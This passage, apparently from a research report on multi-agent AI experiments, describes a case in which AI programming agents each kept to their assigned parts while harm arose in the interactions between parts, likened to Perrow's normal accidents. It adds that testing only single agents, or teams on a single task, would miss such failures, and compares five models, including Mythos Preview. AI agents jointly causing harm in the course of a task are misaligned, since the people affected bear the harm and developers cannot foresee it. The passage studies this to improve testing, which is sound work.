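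Of all these experiments, this one fits the complexity explanation best, because the result can be explained without assuming that any agent had an unwanted aim. The programmers mostly kept to their assigned parts, as developers train agents to do, and the harm arose between the parts, much as in the accidents that Perrow called normal. Unlike Perrow's accidents, though, this one could be remedied by better management.

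A developer who had tested only single agents would not have anticipated the problem. Testing teams on only one task would not have been enough either, since Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task and the smallest, about three points, on the news recommender.
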